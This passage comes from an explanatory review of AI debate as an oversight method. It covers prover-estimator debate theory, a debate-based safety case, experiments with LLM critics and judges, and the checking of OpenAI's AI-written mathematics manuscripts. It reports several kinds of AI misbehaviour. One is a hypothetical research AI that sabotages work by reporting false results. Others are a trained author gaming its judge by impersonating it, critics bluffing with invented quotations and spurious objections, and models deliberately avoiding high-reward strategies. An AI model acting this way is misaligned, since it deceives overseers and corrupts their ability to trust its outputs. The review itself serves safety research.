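where η is as small as Bob's computing budget allows. An Alice who is right 60% of the time therefore earns at most about 60% of the maximum. If the conditions for an honest Alice hold on nearly all questions, she answers correctly more than 1 − 4ε of the time at equilibrium. With ε = 0.1, that guarantees only 60%, and a guarantee of 99% requires ε = 0.0025.

Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice cannot, on average, tell them from the truth. The proof constructs them by gradient descent, which starts with equal probabilities and repeatedly corrects any error that Alice could exploit. The number of corrections is limited, so the resulting strategy needs only limited computation.

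However, each correction requires the true answers, so nobody can run this procedure. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. The bound on his work also includes a factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. In the theory, this factor counts as a constant because q doesn't grow with the question, but for 32 subclaims it is about 18 billion billion.

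### The stability assumption

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims have an even smaller effect on its conclusion. Let pᵢ be the correct probability of subclaim i given the earlier ones, which is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. The argument is (ε, ρ)-stable, for 0 < ε < 1/2 and 0 < ρ < 1, if

|P(the claim holds under p) − P(the claim holds under p′)| < ρε

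for every alternative set of probabilities p′ in which each p′ᵢ differs from pᵢ by less than ε. The main theorems set ρ to 1/2. With ε = 0.1, this means that moving every subclaim by just under 10 percentage points must move the conclusion by less than 5. The five clues pass, since at 90% each, at least three hold 99% of the time.

If one wrong step would overturn an argument, the argument is always unstable. Suppose every step is true, so each starts at 100%, and then only one step is lowered to 92%. The conclusion also falls to 92%, a change of 8 points when the limit is 5. The same problem arises for every value of ρ below 1, because stability requires the conclusion to fall by less than the step does, and here it falls by the same amount. Chains of deductions are therefore unstable, and so are computations split into halves, which the paper gives as a natural way to divide a problem.

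The paper acknowledges that the requirement rules out some correct but delicate arguments. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes concluded that the requirement excludes any proof in which every step has to be right. Irving replied by listing the protocol's other requirements and did not dispute this.

Under the scoring rule, Bob can do better by rejecting a correct program than by accepting it. Suppose a program has 12,800 functions and all of them work. Bob can give the whole program a 0% probability of being correct and say that exactly one function is broken, without knowing which. This denies Alice the $1 bonus. A person then confirms that the function she picks works, but Bob's probability for it was off by only 1/12,800, so she wins just 50 cents. To reject the letter's date outright in the same way, Bob would have to be wrong by an average of 60 percentage points about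 each clue.

Alice still earns slightly more than she would for an obfuscated argument, but her 50 cents is 1/12,800 of the top stake, which is also the chance that one random check finds a single broken function. The protocol therefore has no clear advantage over random checks for arguments that depend on every step.

The appendix measures sensitivity on a different scale, on which ρ can be greater than 1 and an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) after d levels of subclaims. If a claim needs all q of its subclaims to be true, ρ equals q. If it needs only a majority and all of them are true, ρ is below 2 for any q. With three levels of 101 subclaims each, Alice's minimum earnings are about a fifteenth of the top stake when each claim needs only a majority, but about one part in 104 million when each claim needs every subclaim.

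### Making an argument stable

One way to make a fragile argument stable is to replace each question to a person with several questions about independent pieces of evidence and take the majority answer. John von Neumann used the same idea in 1956 to design reliable machines from unreliable parts. As with votes among crowd workers, taking the majority helps only if the errors are independent. If all the sources copied a single source, the majority answer would be no more reliable than that source.

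*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges that questioning the judge can't establish that sources are independent. This affects safety as well as usefulness, because a vote among sources that share an error can support a false conclusion. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, argues that a prover could supply evidence that looks independent but isn't. Its author doesn't work on debate and posted the argument so that others could check it.

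Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly. Irving explained that without this condition, one could translate any problem into algebra, as in probabilistically checkable proofs, and get plenty of independent evidence. But Alice may know that a proof is sound without being able to answer questions about its algebraic version.

Barnes called the technical work impressive but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She argued that a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting the sound arguments that resemble obfuscated ones, and she didn't think the new protocol solved her original examples. Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute thought the result should significantly change the views of most people familiar with the problem.

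The protocol seems to remove the incentive to make obfuscated arguments, at least in theory, but it probably still gives little credit to a sound proof that depends on every one of its many steps.

### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might use this protocol to argue that an AI system is safe. The hypothetical system does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. One copy advises the developers but cannot run code. Another works in an isolated data center for perhaps 12 hours at a time, doing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back a report.

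The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has nearly reached the best strategies for both debaters.
- At that point, the system gives wrong answers at no more than a stated rate.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low during use.
- Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues say that the protocol returns no answer when an argument isn't stable, so instability doesn't produce false answers. They add that the protocol isn't very useful if this happens on a large share of the relevant questions. It could happen often with AI-written proofs and programs.

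The safety case limits the rate of wrong answers, so it is poorly suited to a single planted flaw that could do great harm. Buhl and colleagues restrict their main argument to settings where a few mistakes are tolerable. They also need evidence that the models haven't deliberately avoided trying strategies that would earn high rewards, and they don't yet know how to get it. They don't think anyone can currently make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

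### Training a prover and an estimator

The first claim in that list is that training reaches the right strategies. Guan and Hou (2026) tested this claim in *When Debate Fails*. They describe their work as the first complete experiment with prover-estimator debate. They trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, using the same starting model for both roles. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about passages that are often several thousand words long. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

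Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates to make its probabilities more accurate. They updated the prover after every fifth batch, or about 20 times in 100 batches, rewarding it for finding the estimator's errors and for making arguments that led to correct answers.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. In the main experiment with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy on subclaims stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behavior hardly changed from the original model's. With the larger models, the reward stayed close to zero and the estimator's errors still fluctuated widely. The eight-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 batches.

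In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims became less and less relevant to the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

These results are weak evidence against the theorems, which assume a stable argument, a prover that can answer every subclaim, and an estimator that plays well against that prover. The experiment met none of these conditions. It also rewarded the estimator for accuracy instead of giving it whatever the prover lost. Guan and Hou agree that their results don't refute the theory. They used shallow debates and didn't test obfuscated arguments, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol can defeat such arguments.

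The results are more relevant to whether ordinary training can find the strategies that the theorems prove exist. Guan and Hou call the failure structural, attributing it to a mismatch between the game's incentives and how models learn rather than to small scale, but their evidence doesn't establish this. With so few updates and such weak models, learning might have failed even with ideal incentives, and they themselves list model size and computing power among the likely causes. They propose making the judge's verdicts reliable and training the estimator separately before testing hidden flaws.

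Brown-Cohen and Irving had warned a year earlier that the protocol as written might be too restrictive for a practical training method. In the discussion of their post, Irving said that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and that his team wanted to build data sets to detect them. Barnes suggested judging such experiments by whether they get the right answer with very high reliability, rather than by whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

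## Language models as challengers

In prover-estimator debate, the honest side does not have to name the flaw. Most experiments with language models use a simpler setup, in which one model writes an answer, a second model, usually called a critic, acts as the challenger, and a judge decides. The critic's usefulness depends on how often it finds the flaw, how often it attacks sound work and whether the judge recognizes a correct objection. Early tests with planted errors include Saunders and colleagues (2022), on summaries, and CriticGPT (2024), on bugs in code.

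### Detecting an error and locating it

A model can reject a flawed proof without identifying the error. Such a rejection doesn't help a judge who inspects only the step the challenger names, so detecting that a proof is flawed and finding the error need separate scores. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) measured both in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. They gave 24 models 300 short proofs in propositional logic, about half of them flawed. Each model had to classify each proof as correct or incorrect and, if it was incorrect, give the line, type and a description of the first error. A proof-checking program supplied the right answers.

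| Model | Right verdict | Right verdict and right explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 92% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% |

The gap between the two columns consists of flawed proofs that a model rejected while naming the wrong place or the wrong type of error. There were about 30 such proofs for o3, a fifth of the flawed ones, and about 84 for GPT-4o, more than half. GPT-4o's verdicts were no more accurate than chance.

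These scores put a lower limit on q for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It located the error in every proof it correctly rejected, and it gave the wrong verdict on about nine of the 300 proofs. Even if all nine were flawed proofs that it accepted, it located the error in roughly 94% of the flawed proofs.

Most of these errors were mistakes that other models made in writing proofs, though Arkoudas and Batzoglou injected errors into some proofs from a theorem prover. The proofs were short, with a median of 29 steps. The best models did only slightly worse as proofs approached 50 lines, but Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that even the strongest struggle with a harder set, in which proofs run to hundreds of lines and have many nested assumptions.

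Overall accuracy can hide such a failure when flaws are rare. If nine of 50 proofs contain an error, a model that answers "correct" every time scores 82% without reading the proofs or finding any of the errors.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two abilities on arguments in ordinary language. Its five datasets cover medicine, science, mathematics, programming, and a mix of law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. Experts marked the errors or checked the solutions. A model got credit for naming an error only if its description matched the expert's, as judged by a Claude Sonnet model. The table shows the best score on each task, so the scores may come from different models. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of sound solutions a model accepted with the share of its acceptances that were right.

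| Material | Verdict (F1) | Names the error | Comparison for naming the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3, also shown the correct solution) |
| Problems based on theorems | 0.87 | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3, also shown the correct solution) |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 76.8% | 59.6% (human experts) |
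| Law, sentence by sentence | 0.90 | 81.9% | 58.7% (human experts) |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 0.90 | 86.6% | 86.7% (one expert) |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 81.9% | 84.6% (majority of three clinicians) |

The science questions come closest to a planted flaw, because experts wrote the flawed solutions on purpose. They also have the table's lowest score for naming the error, 69.1%. But the questions themselves are hard, and some misses may be disagreements about where an argument first goes wrong. Even when given the correct solution, o3 agreed with the experts only 78.5% of the time.

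Models that detected errors equally well often differed in how well they named them. On the science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it named the error less often. The ranking also changed with the subject. The model o3 led in medicine, science and programming, while the Claude models did well at explaining errors in law, where o3-mini and GPT-4o did very poorly. A challenger's record in one field is therefore a poor guide to its q in another. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well score higher.

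### Compared with random checks

When one of an answer's N segments is flawed, a single challenge chosen by an opponent is more likely to find the flaw than k random checks if the opponent's probability of picking the flawed segment, q, exceeds k/N. In a 29-step proof with one flawed step, a single random check finds the flaw 3.4% of the time. The judge would need 28 random checks to match Gemini 3.1 Pro's 94% success rate as the challenger.

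Even a weak challenger passes this test easily. DeepSeek-V3 tied for the lowest score for right explanations, 23%, or about 69 of the 300 proofs. It accepted only nine proofs, so in at least 60 of those 69 cases the proof was flawed and it found the error. That is about 40% of the flawed proofs. A judge reading steps at random would have to read 12 of the 29 steps in each proof to match that rate.

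This comparison somewhat understates how well random checks work, because a proof may contain several errors. The model had to identify the first one, while a judge checking random steps could find any of them. On the graduate-level science solutions, where experts planted the errors, the best model scored 69.1%. To do as well against a single flaw, a judge would have to read a random 69% of the steps.

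Ordinary mistakes, by contrast, can be common. In Recchia and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence material, experts marked 31% of the surgery sentences, about half of the law sentences and 62% of the Lojban sentences as flawed. A judge who reads one sentence at random therefore has a good chance of getting a flawed one without any help.

None of these studies compared a model's picks with random picks when judges inspected the same amount. Their answers were also short enough to read in full. To test this on long answers, researchers could plant one flaw in each of 200 answers of 400 segments. One group of judges would inspect 20 random segments of each answer and reach the flaw in about ten answers. Another group would inspect up to 20 segments picked by a model. If the model's picks included the flaw in 30 answers, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. The test would also need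 sound answers, to count how often each group wrongly rejects one.

### Objections to sound work

DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, including well over 90% of the sound ones. Its objections were therefore almost worthless as verdicts. About half of all the proofs were flawed, compared with at most about 52% of those it rejected. The objections were useful only for showing a judge which line to read.

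Whether that is enough depends on the judge. A program that checks the disputed line would dismiss every false objection, so DeepSeek-V3's objections could catch about 40% of the flawed proofs without causing any sound ones to be rejected. A person who upheld one false objection in ten would reject nearly 10% of the sound proofs. Llama 3.1 405B had the opposite fault. It accepted 84% of all proofs, so it caught at most about a third of the flawed ones. The best models tended to miss errors more often than they raised false objections.

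The text of a false objection sometimes contains signs that it is false. GPT-4.1 reported an error in a sound proof, then used the error description field to reason at length back and forth before concluding that the proof was correct. DeepSeek-V3's error descriptions averaged 281 characters when they were right and 424 when it had rejected a sound proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest using length as an easily measured warning sign, though a critic could evade this check by writing less.

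Other false objections are short and sound authoritative. The instructions defined A and not-A as complements, in either order. GPT-5.2 still rejected steps because one formula was supposedly the wrong way round, while accepting the same pattern in other proofs. A judge can dismiss such an objection at once if they know the rule, but may miss the error if they rely on the critic to explain the rule.

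### Whether judges use a correct objection

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic improves the verdicts of a weaker model. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out a rule from examples. One model proposed and defended an answer, and another copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. The judge, a weaker model, saw the problem and the whole answer and decided whether it was correct. For comparison, the same judge also judged answers with only the proposer's arguments.

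Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by always giving the same verdict. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
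|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Grids | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

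Critics helped when they could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. In the last two pairs, they were no better at this than the judge. The judges in those pairs also checked less when they had a critic, and tended to summarize its opinion instead of testing it. Both problems occurred in the same two pairs, so it's unclear from the experiment which mattered more. Elasky and colleagues had only five pairs, so they treat this condition for when critics help as a hypothesis.

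Whether a model helped as a critic depended on its advantage over the judge. Being better at checking answers than at producing them wasn't enough, since that was true of every critic, including the two that didn't help. Before relying on a critic, somebody would have to measure its advantage over the judge on the kind of work in question.

In the three successful pairs, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. On the programming problems, a second independent defense of the answer did not produce the same gain. Rebuttals brought no measurable further improvement, and judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94 to 99% of the time.

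These results are encouraging about r, but they don't measure it directly. The scores are for whole answers, so a judge could reject a wrong answer without understanding the critic's objection. The critics also weren't trained to win debates, and they erred mostly by approving wrong answers. In the successful pairs, the judge's score stayed within three points of the critic's, so the judge might also follow a dishonest critic.

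Recchia and colleagues' programming data contain a harder test of whether a judge understands an objection. Some arguments reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons, such as correctly calling it faulty but blaming a line that works. The best model correctly explained what was wrong with these arguments 40.1% of the time, compared with 26.4% for human experts. The experts often disagreed, so some cases may have been ambiguous. A judge who upholds an objection that blames the wrong line is right to reject the program, but a developer who then changes that line will leave the real flaw in place.

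### Human judges and weaker models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* studied claims that judges could not easily check. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, one for each statement, and the judge chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

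Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. This is a large gain, but a single judge's verdict is still weak evidence, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy did not improve when judges heard a single adviser argue for one statement (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments met that threshold.

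Language models acting as judges had mixed results. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Larger panels of models were no more accurate than smaller ones.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 remained far more accurate than the human judges after the debate, although the humans were better at changing their minds in the right direction. The models were right about 85% of the time before the debate, so they had much less room to improve.

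The models that benefited from a critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiment also had an easier task in one respect, because they could trace a program or compare a proposed rule with a grid. A judge who hears two conflicting accounts of aviation history has little to calculate. The critics in that experiment could agree with a correct answer, whereas one of the two debaters in the human experiment always had to defend a falsehood. Neither experiment tested whether anyone could find a planted flaw, so neither provides a value of q.

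### Training critics to win

So far, the critics have mostly worked without a reward for winning. Training gives them one, and gives the author a reason to prepare for their attacks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model learns from the ratings of another model, the judge. Its main weakness is reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

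Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge rated it. In debate training, the same model also learned to write critiques. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. If six were favorable, for example, the solution writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

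Without a critic, the judge's ratings kept rising while accuracy first rose and then fell. The author learned to impersonate the judge or the critic in its solutions, for example by inserting comments on how convincing they were. By 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time, and by 60% it did so almost always. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

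With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model directly on the correct answers. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The improvement of two percentage points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. That matters when nobody knows the correct answers, because developers then can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

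The critic had a word limit. In early experiments without one, it wrote longer and longer attacks, and the judge decided against the author on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. A hundred words are enough to say that step 12 divides by zero but may be too few to explain a subtle error, so the limit could lower r for the flaws that are hardest to see.

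Even with the limit, the critic became less honest about correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded that they were correct, but by the end it rarely did. Kenton and colleagues had instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode the instruction. It pointed out steps that the author had skipped, but it also complained about trivial ambiguities in the problems' wording.

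Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this behavior in principle. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts, and say that even lying is acceptable because developers will use only the author's first answer after training. That standard is reasonable for training, but someone who uses the critic to audit one finished answer needs a different one, because each false objection may cause the judge to reject sound work. Brown-Cohen and Kenton admit that the critic's capital letters and talk of "catastrophic" flaws did not inspire confidence.

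Kenton and colleagues report that, in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), the same training runs that raised mathematical accuracy also taught the critic to win by exploiting the judge with spurious objections. They point out that the model had almost mastered its easier problems before training, and suggest that this was why Wells and colleagues restricted its hidden reasoning. An author can evidently improve while its critic becomes less truthful, so better answers after training are not evidence of a better challenger.

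### Weaker judges, rebuttals and fixed critics

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the author had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the author reply made the judge more reliable and restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. A reply had made no difference with the stronger judge, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add nothing when the judge checks objections for itself.

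The researchers then told the author to give wrong answers. At first it did, sometimes mentioning the instruction in its solution. With training, it soon learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, with or without a critic. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. An instruction that training can easily override is very different from a settled aim to plant a flaw.

The research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether a critic needs to improve along with the author, using a cheaper substitute for training. For each of 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal mathematics, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. It then simulated training by favoring the texts that the judge scored best for the side that wrote them. Each question cost about $500.

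Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one did not significantly improve accuracy further, though the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small gain. Rebuttals helped with programs and puzzles but hurt in formal mathematics.

These results seem to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, in which critics that did not learn alongside the author were no better than no critic. The difference may lie in how strongly the author is optimized to win. A long training run gives the author many more chances to find a fixed critic's blind spots than choosing the best of a few solutions does.

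Arcadia Alignment also noticed that false objections can make the judge distrust a critic and ignore a correct objection that comes later. To save money, Arcadia had its critics write without hidden reasoning. They would claim a flaw, retract it, claim another, and sometimes reach a real error only after several false starts. A critic that reasons before it writes can leave out the false starts.

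In a final experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested separately whether the critic could recognize wrong solutions and whether it could convince the judge that they were wrong. They trained the critic on a fixed set of solutions, using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately when its reward depended on its own verdicts, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them, in which case improving the judge would have helped more than improving the critic.

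## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts included claimed solutions to many famous open problems, and none had been peer reviewed. Kenton and colleagues could tell when their critic was wrong because they had the correct answers, but nobody had correct answers to check these manuscripts against.

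According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. People need far longer to check a result. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 of the families and notes that some manuscripts run to 170–200 pages.

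About 42% of the main results come with a formalization, a version in Lean that a computer can check. OpenAI verified the others to varying degrees. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

### One sign error, three withdrawals

The first serious problem, a sign error, came to light within a day, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of it on October 7. Retraction Watch reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others that depended on the first. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements, and clarify hypotheses and dependencies, though one revision only updated an obsolete citation.

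Accounts differ on who found the error. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* contains both versions. Both could be true if a reader reported the error while OpenAI was checking the manuscripts, but the accounts don't settle this. The withdrawal counts as a success for readers who choose what to check only if outside experts found the error; otherwise it is little evidence of how well such readers do.

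The number of withdrawals has not grown since. Infobae still counted three on November 29, and Eigner and colleagues, also writing in November, report 719 manuscripts, which is 722 minus the three withdrawn.

Smaller errors seem to be common. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-based checker, OSVerify, that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. It's unclear whether all eleven preprints belong to the October release, though one concerns the Kakeya problem in four dimensions, which that release also covers.

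These are all errors that a model made. Nobody has shown that any of them was planted.

### What a random sample would have found

Suppose a journal had drawn 50 of the 722 manuscripts at random and had experts read each one in full. The chance of drawing the manuscript with the original sign error is 50/722, or 7%. The chance of drawing at least one of the three withdrawn manuscripts is

1 − C(719, 50)/C(722, 50),

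or 19%. The table adds two broader groups.

| Manuscripts counted as flawed | Number | Chance that a sample of 50 includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The one with the original error | 1 | 7% |
| All those withdrawn | 3 | 19% |
| All those withdrawn or revised by October 7 | 17 | 71% |
| 5% of the release (hypothetical) | 36 | 93% |

Even the 19% is somewhat too high, because a reader who drew one of the two dependent manuscripts and trusted the borrowed construction would have missed the problem. If the experts had read only a random tenth of each manuscript, their chance of seeing the wrong sign itself would have been 0.7%.

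The first three rows count only errors already found. Undiscovered errors would make a sample more likely to contain one and would change what can be inferred from it about the whole release. If all 50 manuscripts were sound, the journal could be 95% confident that fewer than 41 of the 722 were flawed, but there could still be many more than three. If five of the 50 had fatal errors, the best estimate would be 10% of the release, or about 72 manuscripts. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%, but the three withdrawals would clearly be a small part of the problem.

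The result would also depend on what the experts counted as a flaw. All eleven preprints that OSVerify checked contained a nontrivial mistake, but none of the mistakes overturned a preprint's main conclusion. In a sample of similar manuscripts, the error rate would be 100% and the rate of overturned main conclusions would be zero, so the experts would have to record the two separately.

Sampling the release cannot show how often the model fails, because OpenAI chose what to publish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also list the problems its model could not solve. OpenAI says there are thousands of them. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids this selection by testing language models on randomly sampled conjectures.

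### Specialists who choose what to read

A random draw will often assign a manuscript to someone with no particular interest in it. Specialists instead pick the problems they know best, so they should be more likely to recognize an error when they reach it. They also have a reason to read carefully if they want to use the result.

But they leave a lot unread, and the most obscure manuscripts may get no readers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Xie chose 38 families because their problems were prominent, and did not systematically examine families that mainly improve existing bounds.

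The small number of withdrawals, like a small number of disputes in a rollup, may therefore only mean that few people have looked closely. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the results without a Lean proof.

Specialists may also check a prominent manuscript without checking what it depends on. One manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Xie notes that the argument relies on other OpenAI manuscripts, including one on modularity at the prime 2 that has no formalization. A specialist could read every line of the proof and still miss an error in a manuscript it relies on. The sign error spread to two manuscripts through this kind of dependence.

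The manuscripts' writing deters some well-qualified readers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out. Other mathematicians may refuse to read the manuscripts on principle. The Association for Human Mathematics has asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

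OpenAI has since given specialists the first look at one proof. On October 26 it announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Withholding the proof spares other mathematicians from reading it if it is unsound, but prevents anyone outside the committee from finding a mistake.

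### Checking every step

Formal checking avoids the problem of choosing where to look. Somebody, usually a model, rewrites the theorem and its proof in Lean. A small, trusted program then accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This is equivalent to having a judge who never misses an error read every segment of the formal version. A fatal sign error in one line of a 200-page argument can't get through unless the translator corrects it without saying so.

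Formalizing a hard theorem used to take people years, but models have made it much faster. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours in September to develop its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and that formalization and verification took another 17. Models still fail to formalize some proofs. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) provides 50 theorems from a leading journal as a challenge for automated provers. By October 2, the best system had formally proved 40 of them. The other ten also come from published papers, so the lack of a formal proof is weak evidence that a theorem is wrong.

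Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. OpenAI took roughly this approach in August, when it published ten results and had its model formalize each one. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all the solutions at about $2,000. Specialists still found problems that Lean is not designed to detect. According to Scientific American, those who read the nearly 250-page paper concluded that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent literature without citing them properly.

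A Lean label doesn't always mean that all of a family's claims were formalized. Of the 38 prominent families, Xie counts 19 with a formalized main result and five with only a companion result or supporting lemmas formalized. For at least one of the 19, the Lean files inspected covered only part of the family's claims. Xie didn't run any of the Lean code, so the labels show that files exist but not whether they pass.

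### When Lean checks something else

A proof that passes in Lean establishes the statement written in Lean, which may not be the statement in the manuscript. Eigner and colleagues distinguish the author's claim, the formal version and the result of the computer check. Lean makes that result reliable for the formal version, but it doesn't test whether the formal version matches the author's claim.

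A mismatch can be as small as one word. If a translator turns "odd" into "prime", the result may still be a valid theorem. Lean's conventions can also cause mismatches. For example, Lean defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. Suppose a manuscript claims that the smallest number with a certain property is below 100. If no number has the property, the claim makes no sense, but its literal translation into Lean is true because 0 is below 100.

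Such mistakes are common even when people write the formal statements. The researchers wrote and reviewed formal statements of the 50 *Annals* theorems by hand, and language models then found mistakes in 11 of these statements (22%). In seven other papers, the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. Another collection, FormalConjectures, contained 3,604 formal statements on October 2 and had already needed 511 corrections of this kind.

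Nobody has published a comparable error rate for OpenAI's release. Xie lists 17 of the 19 formalized families as having a main statement that matches the manuscript, but these judgments come mostly from AI models that read the files. Two models can misread a claim in the same way, so their agreement is not strong evidence.

The formal proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the polynomial

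p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

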